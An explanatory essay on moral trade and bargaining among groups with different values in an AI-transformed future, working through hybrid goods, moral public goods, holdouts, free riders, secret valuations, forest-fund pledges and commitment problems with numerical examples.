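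### Different places, times and risks

Groups with more resources may have more differences to exploit through trade. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), Brian Tomasik suggested that agents with different values who compete for power may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies this idea to a future in which people can settle other galaxies.

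Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* gives the example of environmentalists, who want to preserve natural ecosystems, and utilitarians, who want to spread joy as widely as possible. If each group starts with half of the Earth and half of every galaxy within reach, the environmentalists can trade their share of the galaxies for the rest of the Earth. Both groups then get nearly everything they want. The environmentalists could start with far less than half and still trade for the whole Earth, since the utilitarians regard it as one planet among very many.

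Groups can also trade when they care about different times. A group that wants to help people alive today can sell its claims on the distant future to a group that doesn't mind waiting. Similarly, a group that is happy to gamble can buy a cautious group's claim to a galaxy that aliens may already occupy. Groups may also want different kinds of resources. For example, one might want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from their star. In each case, a minority can get most of what it wants if the majority has little use for it.

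### Hybrid goods

Two groups that want the same resources may be able to use them in a way that serves both. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls this a *hybrid good*, and calls two moral views *resource-compatible* if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both.

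A simple example can be used to calculate when a hybrid good is worth making. Suppose two groups, Ash and Birch, own 60 and 40 of the 100 units of resources. Each group has its own good, which is worth 1 per unit to that group and nothing to the other, so without a deal Ash gets 60 and Birch gets 40. A hybrid good is worth h per unit to both groups.

Suppose each group turns 10 of its units into the hybrid. Each gives up 10 and gets back 20h, because it values the hybrid that the other group makes as much as its own. Both gain if 20h is more than 10, so h must be more than one half. This condition is the same for any shares, not just 60 and 40, as long as each group has something to contribute. If h is one half or less, no deal can benefit both groups. A unit of hybrid then adds at most 1 to their combined value, no more than it would add as either group's own good, so the total can't rise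 above 100.

Shares affect which deals the groups will accept. If h is 0.55 and they convert everything to the hybrid, each gets 55, and Ash will refuse because it already has 60. If each converts 40 units instead, Ash gets 64 and Birch gets 44.

A small group can gain a lot from trade when the large group values the hybrid almost as much as its own good. Suppose Ash owns 99 units, Birch owns 1, and h is 0.98. Birch gives Ash its only unit, and in return Ash turns 25 units into the hybrid. Ash now has 75 units of its own good and 25 of the hybrid, which are worth 99.5 to it, up from 99. The value to Birch rises from 1 to 24.5. Forethought discusses a similar case involving the welfare of digital minds. If most people care little about that welfare but could improve it at little sacrifice to themselves, the few who do care could secure a large improvement through trade.

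### When every view wants more of everything

Forethought expects much smaller gains between views that are *linear* in resources, meaning that the thousandth galaxy is worth as much as the first, and that value the far future as much as the present. These views give no special weight to the Earth or to this century, so they can't gain by dividing up places and times. Their remaining option is hybrids, but if each view's best use of a galaxy is very specific, anything that serves both will probably serve each badly, and h will fall below one half.

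Similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because no act of worship serves both gods. Two groups of utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best could face the same problem.

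Linear views may also become more common. Most people want only so much food and housing, so once AI has made them very rich, they may mainly want things they can always want more of, such as galaxies or copies of themselves. An altruistic group would then mostly be bargaining with others who want the same resources, and its starting share would largely determine what it got. Forethought guesses that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If altruists of the right kind were one in a thousand people overall, they would be about one in a hundred of those competing for galaxies.

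The date of a bargain therefore matters. Someone who lacks a decent house today might sell a claim on a distant galaxy to get one, but after a long economic boom the same person would already have the house and want the galaxy. An early bargain could therefore use few resources to satisfy many people and leave most of the universe to those with linear values. This is less attractive for the sellers, who accept little because they are poor and give up flexible influence before they know what they will want.

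The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Convergence and Compromise*, is hopeful about moral trade but still expects the future to fall at least 90% short of its potential if humanity survives. He once put the expected value of such a future at less than 1% of what it could be. He moved closer to 10% because of some of the arguments about agreement and trade, then came down to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. These figures are personal guesses, and they set aside futures with vast amounts of suffering, which groups might bring about by carrying out threats against one another.

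### Moral public goods

The gains from hybrids between linear views are also limited. Two groups with equal shares can at most double the value they each get, even if the hybrid is perfect for both. Forethought notes that a hundredfold gain would require something close to ideal for a hundred different views at once. It sees more potential in things that everybody values a little.

Paul Christiano calls these *moral public goods*. Many people want them to exist for moral reasons, but nobody wants them enough to pay for them alone. The economist Milton Friedman described the problem in 1962. He wrote that he was distressed by poverty and benefited equally from its relief whoever paid for it, so people might all be willing to give, but only if everyone else did. The million galaxy owners who filled their galaxies with simulations of themselves were in the same position.

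Forethought also considers an example that includes ordinary needs, in which ten billion people share $100 trillion, or $10,000 each. They can spend it on basics such as food and shelter, on simulations of themselves, or on a shared moral aim. A dollar spent on simulations gives the buyer 0.025 units of value. A dollar that anyone spends on the shared aim gives each person only five trillionths of a unit. A dollar spent on basics is worth more to a person than a dollar spent on simulations until they have spent $400 on basics.

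Without a pact, each person spends $400 on basics, $9,600 on simulations and nothing on the shared aim. Under a pact in which everyone contributes equally, the shared aim receives $10 billion for each dollar a person gives up. That is worth 10 billion times five trillionths, or 0.05, which is twice as much as a dollar of simulations. Everyone then prefers to spend $100 on basics and $9,900 on the shared aim. A dictator who owned all $100 trillion would have nobody to make a pact with, and would spend almost all of it on simulations.

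| Who controls the $100 trillion | Basics | Simulations of themselves | Shared moral aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost everything | $0 |
| 10 billion people without a pact | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with a pact | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Forethought infers that spreading power widely would be good if people can coordinate. In this example, each person values simulations five billion times as much as the shared aim, so a pact needs more than five billion members before they prefer it to spending on simulations. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are also quite plausible, and a pact could then work with far fewer people. How selfish people are may then matter less than what they agree on, since people who care even slightly about a shared aim can agree to spend nearly everything on it.

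The conclusion depends on people's preferences. Some people may devote a fixed fraction of their money to moral causes however much good it does. Forethought thinks this describes most donors today, who rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. A pact that makes the shared aim cheaper wouldn't change how much such people spend on it. If private wants have a limit, spreading power can even leave less for the shared aim, because ten billion people's wants would have to be satisfied first instead of one dictator's.

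People may also prefer a narrower pact. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as benefits to everyone. A pact with a billion fellow nationalists is worth ten times as much to this person as a pact with all ten billion people. Moral public goods can therefore shift money from private projects to national ones without reaching the aim that the whole world shares.

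Even when everyone wants the same pact, each person would do best by staying out while everyone else joins. Forethought first hoped that voluntary contracts could solve this, but now thinks a government with the power to tax is more promising. A tax can fund the shared aim even if some people refuse to contribute, but it takes part of their shares without their consent.

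## Why can a few holdouts or free riders block a deal that would benefit everyone?

A voluntary deal needs the consent of everyone who could spoil it, whereas a government can tax people who object. On the Moon, only Birch could spoil the deal, but suppose Birch splits into ten independent mining groups. Each would lose 2 units by leaving the near side alone, so together they would still lose 20. An unmined near side is still worth 30 to Ash, but now any one of the ten groups could spoil it by mining there.

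Ash could pay each group 2.5 units and everyone would gain. But each group knows that Ash gets nothing without its signature. If the other nine settle for 2 each, Ash can pay the tenth up to 12 and still break even. That covers the tenth group's loss of 2 plus the entire surplus of 10. A party that withholds its consent to get a larger payment is a *holdout*. Ash can afford one, but all ten groups are in the same position, and if each demands 12, the total is 120 units.

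Paying the groups one at a time would be worse for Ash. Once it had paid 18 units to the first nine, it could not get that money back, and it would be willing to pay the tenth group up to 30 to save the deal. Ash could end up spending 48 units on something worth 30. It can avoid this by promising to pay only when all ten have signed, but each group still does best by signing last.

American companies that can't repay their bonds face a similar problem. As *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) notes, the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 lets a company restructure its debt only if all the creditors agree. The creditors may all do better if they accept less than they are owed instead of forcing the company into bankruptcy, but each would do better still by refusing while the others accept.

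A deal can also fail even if no one is greedy. If 100 groups must all agree and each has an independent 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all agree is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 37%. These figures are probably too low, because real decisions are rarely independent and a generous offer makes every group more likely to sign. But each additional group that must sign adds another chance that an internal quarrel or an unusual objection will stop the deal.

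### Why holdouts take the risk

Sensible groups might demand a large share even though demanding too much could leave them with nothing. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) modelled why in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*. Several players have to divide a fixed gain, which is worth less to them the longer they take. In each round, every player can first declare that it will reject anything below a certain amount. Each declaration then has a fixed chance of binding the player. Otherwise, it has a loophole that lets the player back down. For example, a government might promise its voters to insist on certain terms and later find an excuse to accept less. A randomly chosen player then proposes a division, and the others vote.

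If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium with costly delay. In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Equilibria without delay exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and there are few enough players. The delay gets worse as the number of players grows. Better information wouldn't prevent it, because the players already know one another's positions and make no mistakes.

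Miettinen and Vanberg give the example of the World Trade Organization, which missed a December 2002 deadline on patents and medicines because a single member prevented consensus. It is hard to tell whether Britain was holding out when it refused to join the fur seal convention of 1897 or stood to lose too much, because a holdout with a small loss has every reason to behave like a party with a large one.

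### Two rational parties with secrets

Even two perfectly rational parties can miss a good deal if each keeps its own valuation secret. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller with one object and a buyer who might want it. They asked whether any bargaining procedure could meet four requirements:

- Honesty: each party does best by reporting its true valuation, provided the other does too.
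- Voluntariness: no party that knows its own valuation expects to lose by taking part.
- Budget balance: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no money from outside.
- Efficiency: the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

They proved that no procedure meets all four if the valuations are independent and could lie anywhere within two overlapping ranges.

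The theorem requires honest reports of valuations, but it still applies to sealed bids, long negotiations and every other bargaining format. Suppose each party tells a trusted adviser its true valuation, and the adviser then haggles exactly as the party would have done. If the party could gain by lying to the adviser, it could also have gained by haggling differently, so it wasn't playing its best strategy to begin with. Any equilibrium of any bargaining game therefore has an honest equivalent with the same results. Economists call this the *revelation principle*.

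To see why the requirements conflict, suppose the buyer pays the valuation the seller reports, and the seller receives the valuation the buyer reports. Neither can get a better price by lying, so both can be honest. But if the buyer's valuation is 30 and the seller's is 20, the buyer pays 20 and the seller receives 30. An outsider has to supply the missing 10, which equals the whole gain from the trade.

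Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out the case in which the buyer's and seller's valuations are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average gain would be 1/6, but an outsider would have to provide a subsidy of at least 1/6 to make this possible. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is then 9/64, about 84% of what is available. The missed trades are the less valuable ones, but they make up about 44% of all the trades that would have benefited both sides.

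A simple procedure does this well. The buyer and seller each name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose Ash uses this procedure to buy from the original, undivided Birch, and each knows only that the other's valuation could be anything from 0 to 60. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its valuation plus 15, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its valuation plus 5. If Ash's valuation is 30 and Birch's is 20, Ash offers 25 and Birch asks for 28⅓. Either price would have suited both, but they make no deal and Birch mines the Moon. Agreeing to reopen talks whenever this happened would not solve the problem, because each would then bargain differently in the first round, and the theorem also covers procedures with many rounds.

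The result depends on what the parties already know. If everybody knew that Ash's valuation was above 25 and Birch's loss was below 22, both would always accept a fixed price of 23. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, found that efficient trade is also possible in some cases where people value the object more as they get richer, whereas Myerson and Satterthwaite had assumed that wealth doesn't affect valuations.

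The Coase theorem needs amending too, because when valuations are secret, who starts with the right to decide can affect the Moon's fate even if bargaining costs nothing. McKelvey and Page (2000) showed in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* that when gains and losses are uniformly distributed, even the most efficient procedure favours leaving things as they are. How the parties divide the right at the start also matters. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer argue in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* that partners who jointly own an asset can always pass it to the one who values it most, as long as no partner starts with too large a share. A partner with a middling share might end up either buying or selling, so it has less reason to overstate or understate the asset's value. A treaty that made Ash and Birch joint owners of the near side might therefore lead to a better decision than one that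 gave it all to either of them.

### Secrets among many parties

A good procedure still captures most of the gains when there are two parties, but may capture almost none when there are many. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement, where each party's gain or loss is known only to that party and is independent of the others'. They proved that under very mild conditions, the probability of agreeing to an efficient proposal goes to zero as the number of parties grows.

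Suppose 100 mining groups could each spoil the Moon. Each is equally likely to lose 1 unit or 3 by staying away, and only the group itself knows which. Their losses would almost certainly total about 200. Ash is willing to pay 250, so a deal would create a surplus of about 50.

A group that would lose 3 won't sign for less than 3, but a group that would lose only 1 can claim that it would lose 3 too. With 100 groups, one group's claim is very unlikely to determine whether the deal goes through, so the group risks almost nothing by exaggerating and could gain 2. To remove this incentive, Ash would have to offer the low-loss groups about 3 as well. That would bring the total to about 300, which is more than Ash will pay, so the deal fails and the surplus of 50 is lost.

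Exaggerating would be much riskier for a single mining group, because Ash might well walk away. With more parties, the risk to each is smaller, because each has less influence on the decision but as much to gain from a higher payment. The same reasoning applies when many people share the cost of something they all want, except that they understate how much they value it.

### Free riders

In these examples every party joins the negotiation. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that a truly voluntary deal must also leave people free to stay away. In their model, each party first decides independently whether to take part, and those who do then bargain as Coase imagined. The bargaining always succeeds, so any failure comes from the decision to take part.

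Suppose Birch is a single group again and will give up its mine for 20 units, while Ash has split into ten groups that each value an unmined near side at 3. If all ten take part, each pays 2 and gains 1. If one stays away, it gains 3 without paying, while the other nine pay about 2.2 each and still gain. More groups may then stay away, until only seven are left, each paying about 2.86 and gaining only 0.14. None of these seven can leave without ending the deal, since six groups would pay at most 18.

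The Moon is safe if exactly seven groups attend the talks, although every group would prefer to be one of the three that don't. The seven gain only 1 unit between them, or about 0.14 each. If attending costs each group 0.15 units, all seven do better by staying away, and the surplus of 10 is lost. Dixit and Olson likewise found that very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium in their model.

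Even without such costs, nothing determines which seven should attend. Suppose every group decides at random, with a probability that makes attending and staying away look equally good. In this example, each attends about 11% of the time, and the chance that at least seven attend is about 1 in 44,000.

One objection to Dixit and Olson's argument is that Coase assumed clear property rights, and nobody has clear rights over something that everyone enjoys whether or not they pay. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) therefore looks at goods whose owners can shut people out. For example, suppose two families on an island each want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8. But if the first family refuses to contribute, the second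 will buy the poor cable and sell the first a connection for 10. The first family then gains 10 instead of 8, and the second gains only 5.

The islanders still get a cable, and together they lose only 1 unit of value. The problem is much milder than in the Moon case because the buyer can make the other family pay for a connection, whereas no one can charge others for the benefits of an unmined Moon or a stable climate. The result also depends on the assumptions that the first family can refuse all talks until the cable is in place and that it cannot make a firm offer of its own beforehand. Ellingsen and Paltseva consider the second assumption more debatable.

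### Oil under Yasuní

In 2007, Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave a large oil deposit untouched beneath Yasuní National Park in the Amazon. In return, he asked the rest of the world for $3.6 billion over 13 years, about half of what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil. The plan became known as Yasuní-ITT, after the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini oilfields. By August 2013, when Correa gave up on it, Ecuador had received only about $13 million, less than 0.5% of the target. Oil production began in 2016. In a 2023 referendum, about 59% of voters chose to leave the remaining oil in the ground.

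Free riding is an obvious explanation, because every country would have benefited from the forest and the lower emissions whether or not it had paid. But donors may instead have doubted that later governments would leave the oil alone, or thought that $3.6 billion would do more good elsewhere. If the donors together valued the outcome at less than Ecuador wanted for it, no deal could have made both sides better off.

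### The forest fund in 2026

Brazil launched a much larger scheme, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, at the UN climate conference in Belém in 2025. Governments and private investors provide capital, the fund invests it, and part of the return goes to countries that keep their tropical forests standing. Satellite images show how much forest is left, and the payments shrink if a country loses some. Sponsors such as Norway lend their money and expect it back, so they give up much less than Yasuní's donors would have.

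The fund has many supporters but too little money. BusinessGreen's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility turns one, and is billions short* (2026) reported that it had an interim charter and a board, and that the World Bank hosted it. Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026) reported that the EU and 66 countries had endorsed it. But on 11 November 2026, Brazil's environment minister said it had raised only $7.8 billion of the $10 billion it wanted from governments and philanthropists by the end of the year. The only new money at a summit that day was $88 million from philanthropies. Canada then offered a loan of up to 560 million Canadian dollars, and in Energi og Klima's *Milliarder til verdens regnskoger*, Norway's environment minister put the total at about $8.4 billion. The original long-term target was $125 billion, although the fund's backers now discuss $50 billion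 for a first stage.

Several of the pledges depend on what other sponsors contribute. Norway has offered to lend up to $3 billion, on conditions listed in the Norwegian government's *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)*. Sponsor countries must raise at least $10 billion by the end of 2026, and Norway must not provide more than 20% of the total. Other sponsors would therefore have to put in $8 billion before Norway lent $2 billion, and $12 billion before it lent the full $3 billion. The Norwegian parliament must also approve the loan. Indonesia has promised $1 billion once Brazil goes ahead with its own contribution.

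Such conditions protect a sponsor from paying into a fund that is too small to work. They also encourage others to give, because their contributions can release Norway's. But if enough sponsors wait for one another, none of them pays.

In the Moon example, each of Ash's ten groups could pledge 2 units on condition that all ten did so. A group that refused would lose its gain of 1 if that ended the deal. But the other nine would still gain by contributing about 2.2 each, so a group could refuse and count on them to go ahead without it. To prevent this free riding, the groups would have to rule out a second attempt at a deal. That would give each group a veto, which a would-be free rider could use to hold out for a smaller contribution.

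A strict condition can also block a good deal. If one group valued the unmined Moon at only 1 unit, it would rightly refuse to pay 2, even though the ten groups together would value it at 28, well above the 20 that Birch needs. Conditional pledges keep the deal voluntary and need no outside money, but they don't guarantee an efficient outcome.

### Making it costly to refuse

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem means any other remedy that makes people honest must give up voluntariness, budget balance or efficiency. They describe an earlier scheme, by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, that gives up voluntariness. It produces efficient decisions with no outside money, but some people, once they know their own valuations, can expect to do worse than with no deal. A subsidy gives up budget balance instead, but a deal that includes every group in the world has no outsider to provide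 one.

Krier proposes several remedies for holdouts in a neighbourhood where a developer needs every homeowner's agreement. In the first, the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, everyone receives the same payment. Krier argues that members have no reason to exaggerate, since a higher entry wouldn't increase their own payment and might prevent the deal.

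The club would work well for the ten mining groups that each lose 2 units. It could ask Ash for a single sum between 20 and 30 and divide it equally, leaving only two parties to bargain. It would do much less for the 100 groups with different losses. If every member can still refuse, the common price has to satisfy the one with the highest entry, so that member can raise its own payment by exaggerating after all. Even if everyone is honest, the price has to be 3 and the total 300, but Ash will pay only 250. The club could instead set the price at 2.5 and overrule the members who would lose 3. That decision would be efficient, but those members would no longer be taking part voluntarily. Owners who never joined could still hold out.

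Krier's next remedy is an "option fee" for people who habitually ask too much. Each owner regularly pays a percentage of the price they claim for giving up their right, as in the self-assessed taxes associated with the economist Arnold Harberger. With a fee of 10%, a mining group that would lose 2 units but claims 12 pays 1.2 units each time instead of 0.2. Raising its claim by a unit always adds 0.1 to the fee but brings in an extra unit only if Ash pays, so the group still gains by exaggerating if the chance of that is better than one in ten. The right fee therefore depends on how likely a sale is, which whoever sets the fee may not know.

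A group that really would lose 12 units pays the same fee as one that is bluffing, and it has to keep paying to hold on to what it has. Its share is then no longer secure in the sense the bargaining reply requires. A rich group could also keep up an exaggerated claim for longer than a poor group could keep up an honest one.

Krier's strongest remedy would require anyone who vetoes a project to reimburse the people who lose by the veto. If nine mining groups have settled for 2 units each, a veto by the tenth destroys a gain of 12 for Ash. The tenth group would not pay 12 to avoid a loss of 2, so it would let the deal go ahead. If it stood to lose 15, it would veto and pay. Both decisions are efficient, but a group that used to be free to mine now has to buy permission, so the rule in effect transfers the right to Ash.

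Someone also has to measure the loss. If the reimbursement goes to Ash, Ash has an incentive to exaggerate how much it values the Moon. Paying someone outside the dispute instead would remove that incentive, but the parties' payments would no longer balance. Krier accepts that parties could still stonewall at a rising price, and that people still need to design ways to stop minorities from holding majorities hostage.

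### Letting the majority decide

The most familiar remedy is to stop requiring everyone's consent. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, requiring all but one player to agree eliminates the delay. A player that demands too much risks being left out of the winning coalition, so the players compete to be included. Lowering the requirement further, to two-thirds or a simple majority, does not make agreement any faster.

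Suppose a treaty binds all ten mining groups once nine have signed. A single group can no longer demand 12 units, because Ash needs only nine signatures. But a group that expects the other nine to sign will lose its mine whatever it does, so it should accept even a tiny payment. If every group reasons this way, Ash can get the ban for almost nothing, and the miners lose nearly 20 units between them. Ash could do this even if it valued the unmined Moon at only 5 units, and the ban would then destroy 15 units of value.

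Miettinen and Vanberg's efficiency result doesn't rule this out, because their players divide a gain that is certain to exist, and the model deliberately leaves out harm to those who are outvoted. They cite James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, who described in the 1960s how requiring a larger majority makes decisions less likely to harm any given person, but slower and harder to reach.

A direct vote on a ban can be even harsher. If votes follow resource shares, Ash can use its 60% to ban mining on the near side without paying the original Birch anything. Ash would vote for the ban even if the unmined Moon were worth only 1 unit to it and Birch would lose 20. Birch would still control 40% of the world's resources, but it couldn't use them for what it wanted most.

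Birch could try to buy the ban back, and with only two parties and no secrets it would probably succeed, at a price between 1 and 20 units. With many parties, the original obstacles return. If 60 groups each gain 1 unit from a ban and 40 groups each lose 5, the ban passes at a net cost of 140 units. The 40 could offer enough to change the result, but each would prefer the others to pay, and the 60 would have reason to exaggerate how much they value the ban. The majority could also propose bans it doesn't want, hoping the minority will pay to stop them.

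## What makes the parties keep the deal?

Suppose Ash agrees to pay Birch 25 units to leave the near side unmined, and Ash pays first. Birch could then keep the 25 units and gain another 20 by mining anyway. Ash can foresee this, so it won't pay unless something will stop Birch from mining, and without the deal each group misses a gain of 5 units. Birch would be better off if it could make a *credible commitment*, a promise that Ash has reason to believe, but it can't. Economists call this a *commitment problem*.

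### Paying by the year

Paying in instalments can help keep a deal in place, as it did in the fur seal treaty. Suppose the unmined near side is worth 3 units a year to Ash, Birch loses 2 units a year by not mining it, and Ash pays Birch 2.5 units at the start of each year. Birch gains 0.5 units a year if it keeps the deal. If it takes a payment and mines anyway, it gains 2.5 units that year, but Ash never pays again and Birch returns to its fallback of zero.

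Birch's choice depends on how much it cares about the future. Let δ be the value it places today on a unit it will receive next year. A unit in two years is then worth δ², and so on. Keeping the deal is worth 0.5 × (1 + δ + δ² + ...), which adds up to 0.5/(1 − δ). Breaking it is worth 2.5. Birch therefore keeps the deal if 0.5/(1 − δ) is at least 2.5, which requires δ to be at least 0.8.

Doubt about whether the deal will last lowers δ, just as impatience does. Even a perfectly patient Birch will mine if it thinks there is a one-in-four chance each year that the deal will end for some other reason, such as a change of government in Ash. Next year's benefits from the deal are then worth only 75% as much to Birch as this year's.

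Better terms for Birch make the deal easier to keep. If Ash pays 2.9 units a year, the threshold falls from 80% to about 69%, so Ash may want to give up some of its surplus to make Birch more reliable. The speed of detection matters even more. If Ash takes two years to notice a mine, the threshold rises to about 89%. If Ash pays monthly and can spot an excavator within the month, Birch will comply as long as it values next month at 80% or more of this month, which is equivalent to valuing next year at about 7% of this year.

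If Ash paid at the end of the year instead, the temptation to cheat would shift to Ash, which could enjoy the view and then refuse to pay. Ash would have to value next year about 83% as much as this year to keep its word.

These figures assume that a breach ends the deal for good. But after a breach, both groups would still gain 0.5 a year by starting again, so Birch may expect Ash to resume the deal. If Ash comes back after one year, Birch gains 2 units by cheating and loses only 0.5, so the threat to walk away no longer deters it. A deposit would work better. If Birch forfeits 2 units whenever it mines, it gains nothing from a breach, even if it ignores the future. But both groups have to trust whoever holds the deposit.

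### When one breach is final

The injured party in a repeated deal can respond to a breach in the next round, unless the breach leaves it unable to respond. The political scientist James Fearon describes such a case in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), with two gunslingers in the same town. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Meeting every day for years doesn't make the promise credible, because whoever is killed can't retaliate.

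States could face the same problem if one of them gained a decisive lead in AI. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that countries might make before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of pulling ahead. The winner will have 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each country values every tenfold increase equally, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer a deal that gives them 5,000 each.

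The same caution would help keep the parties in the deal. A country that broke the deal would go from 5,000 units to 10,000 if it succeeded and to 1 if it failed, so on these assumptions it would have to be more than about 92% sure of success to try. But a country that confident would have little reason to fear sanctions or a bad reputation, because it would no longer need anyone's cooperation.

A deal is also harder to protect when breaking it does permanent damage and no party can eliminate another. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a reckless government takes over Birch and starts to mine. If a later government can restore the surface, Ash loses the view only temporarily. If the scars are permanent, the deal has to hold every year, and the chance that it holds for 50 years is about 8%.

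### Promises from a side that is getting stronger

A deal can also fail because one party will be stronger later. Suppose two sides contest who sets a rule for two periods, and setting it is worth 1 unit per period. They can divide this value peacefully, or they can fight, and the winner sets the rule from then on. One side has a 70% chance of winning if it fights now, but a 20% chance if it waits. If they fight, each side loses a tenth of the value still at stake.

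If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2, minus the 0.2 it loses by fighting, or 1.2. The rising side can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.2, or 0.4. Fighting therefore wastes 0.4 of the 2 units available, and both sides would do better with a peaceful split of 1.4 and 0.6.

Now suppose the rising side makes the demands in each period, and the declining side can only accept or fight. In the first period, the rising side can concede at most the whole amount, which is 1. In the second period, the declining side would get only 0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.1 by fighting, so the rising side will leave it 0.1 and keep the rest, whatever it promised earlier. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining side, which fights now because fighting is worth 1.2.

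Both sides in this example know the odds, understand each other perfectly and would like to avoid the damage of fighting. Fearon points out that the declining side attacks because of the peace it would have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked later.

The result partly depends on who makes the demands. If the declining side could make them in the second period, it could hold out for 0.3, since the rising side would get only 0.7 by fighting. Peace could then be worth 1.3 to the declining side, and the two sides could avoid a fight. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found a stricter condition under which bargaining fails whoever makes the demands. The amount one side could secure by fighting must grow by more than the whole surplus from peace. The example would meet this condition if the declining side started with an 80% chance of winning. Fighting would then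 be worth 1.4 to that side, more than any peace could credibly offer.

Secure shares can help here. The rising side gets 0.9 from peace and 0.4 from fighting, so it could add a transfer of between 0.1 and 0.5 from its own resources at the start, and the declining side would have no reason to fight. In Powell's models, by contrast, the weaker side can't transfer enough at once and has to spread its concessions over several periods, during which it becomes strong enough to stop making them. A group that expects to be powerful because it expects to be rich may have the same difficulty, since it doesn't have the money yet and any lender would have to trust it to repay once it was powerful.

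Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts in power also explain two other kinds of conflict. When striking first brings a big advantage, a state that keeps talking gives its rival the chance to strike, which shifts power towards the rival. And when the disputed thing is a source of power, such as a mountain pass, giving it up weakens a state in every later negotiation. A group that traded away its computing power might be in this position. In both cases, each side would prefer some agreements to war, but neither can trust the other to keep them.

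Groups that can't seize one another's resources can still fight over rules by political means. Powell discusses Rui de Figueiredo's work on parties that rarely win elections. When such a party does win, it expects its opponents to return to power soon and reverse its policies, so it makes those policies hard to change, even though this also makes them worse. De Figueiredo found that American fiscal conservatives with a weak hold on the legislature were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items.

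Powell also discusses coups and civil wars. In a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority is willing to keep taxes low to stop the rich from launching a coup during a recession. But the rich know that once the economy recovers, they will no longer be able to threaten a coup and the majority will raise taxes, so they may launch one anyway. Similarly, rebels facing a temporarily weak government may fight on because they expect it to withdraw its concessions once it recovers.

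How often this happens depends on how fast power shifts. Powell suspected that differences in economic growth usually shift military power too slowly to cause wars in this way, though he thought the relevant quantities were very hard to estimate. If AI made one country's economy or weapons improve many times faster than another's, the historical record would be less reassuring.

### Nobody to enforce a contract against the ruler

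In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Acemoglu asked why societies keep bad policies when better ones could leave everyone better off. If the Coase theorem applied to politics, the people who would gain from a better policy could pay whoever ruled to adopt it. He answered that private contracts work because the state enforces them, but nobody enforces a contract against whoever controls the state.

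Suppose citizens pay a ruler to stop seizing their businesses. The ruler can take the money and keep seizing them. If the ruler instead agrees to step down in return for a pension, the citizens will control the state and can stop paying. Whoever holds power after the deal can break it, so the other side won't agree to it.

Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem*. Participants reached better outcomes overall when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some of them could commit and even when they had to redistribute political power to do so. This supports Acemoglu's claim that commitment matters. But participants in a laboratory can rely on the experimenter to enforce the rules, so the experiment doesn't show how rulers and citizens could make binding commitments.

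Krier thinks AI agents would make it harder for governments to break their word. If agents negotiate openly and publish prices, people can see what an official has taken, and automated audits can catch corruption sooner. This would make breaking a deal more politically damaging, which may be enough to restrain a government that voters can remove, but would do less to restrain a ruler who doesn't depend on them. Krier also accepts that the state must still enforce agents' contracts, and gives the example of a delivery company that agrees to pay a clean-air fee and then refuses.

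### How AI might enforce a bargain

Defenders of the bargaining reply can answer that it already assumes secure shares, so something must be securing them. If a court with a police force can stop Birch from seizing 25 of Ash's units, it should also be able to stop Birch from accepting 25 units for a promise not to mine and then mining anyway. Taking payment for a promise and then breaking that promise is much like theft. An institution that prevents theft can already investigate what happened, decide who was in the right and make the offender pay. If shares are secure, then, there is little reason to assume that contracts are unenforceable.

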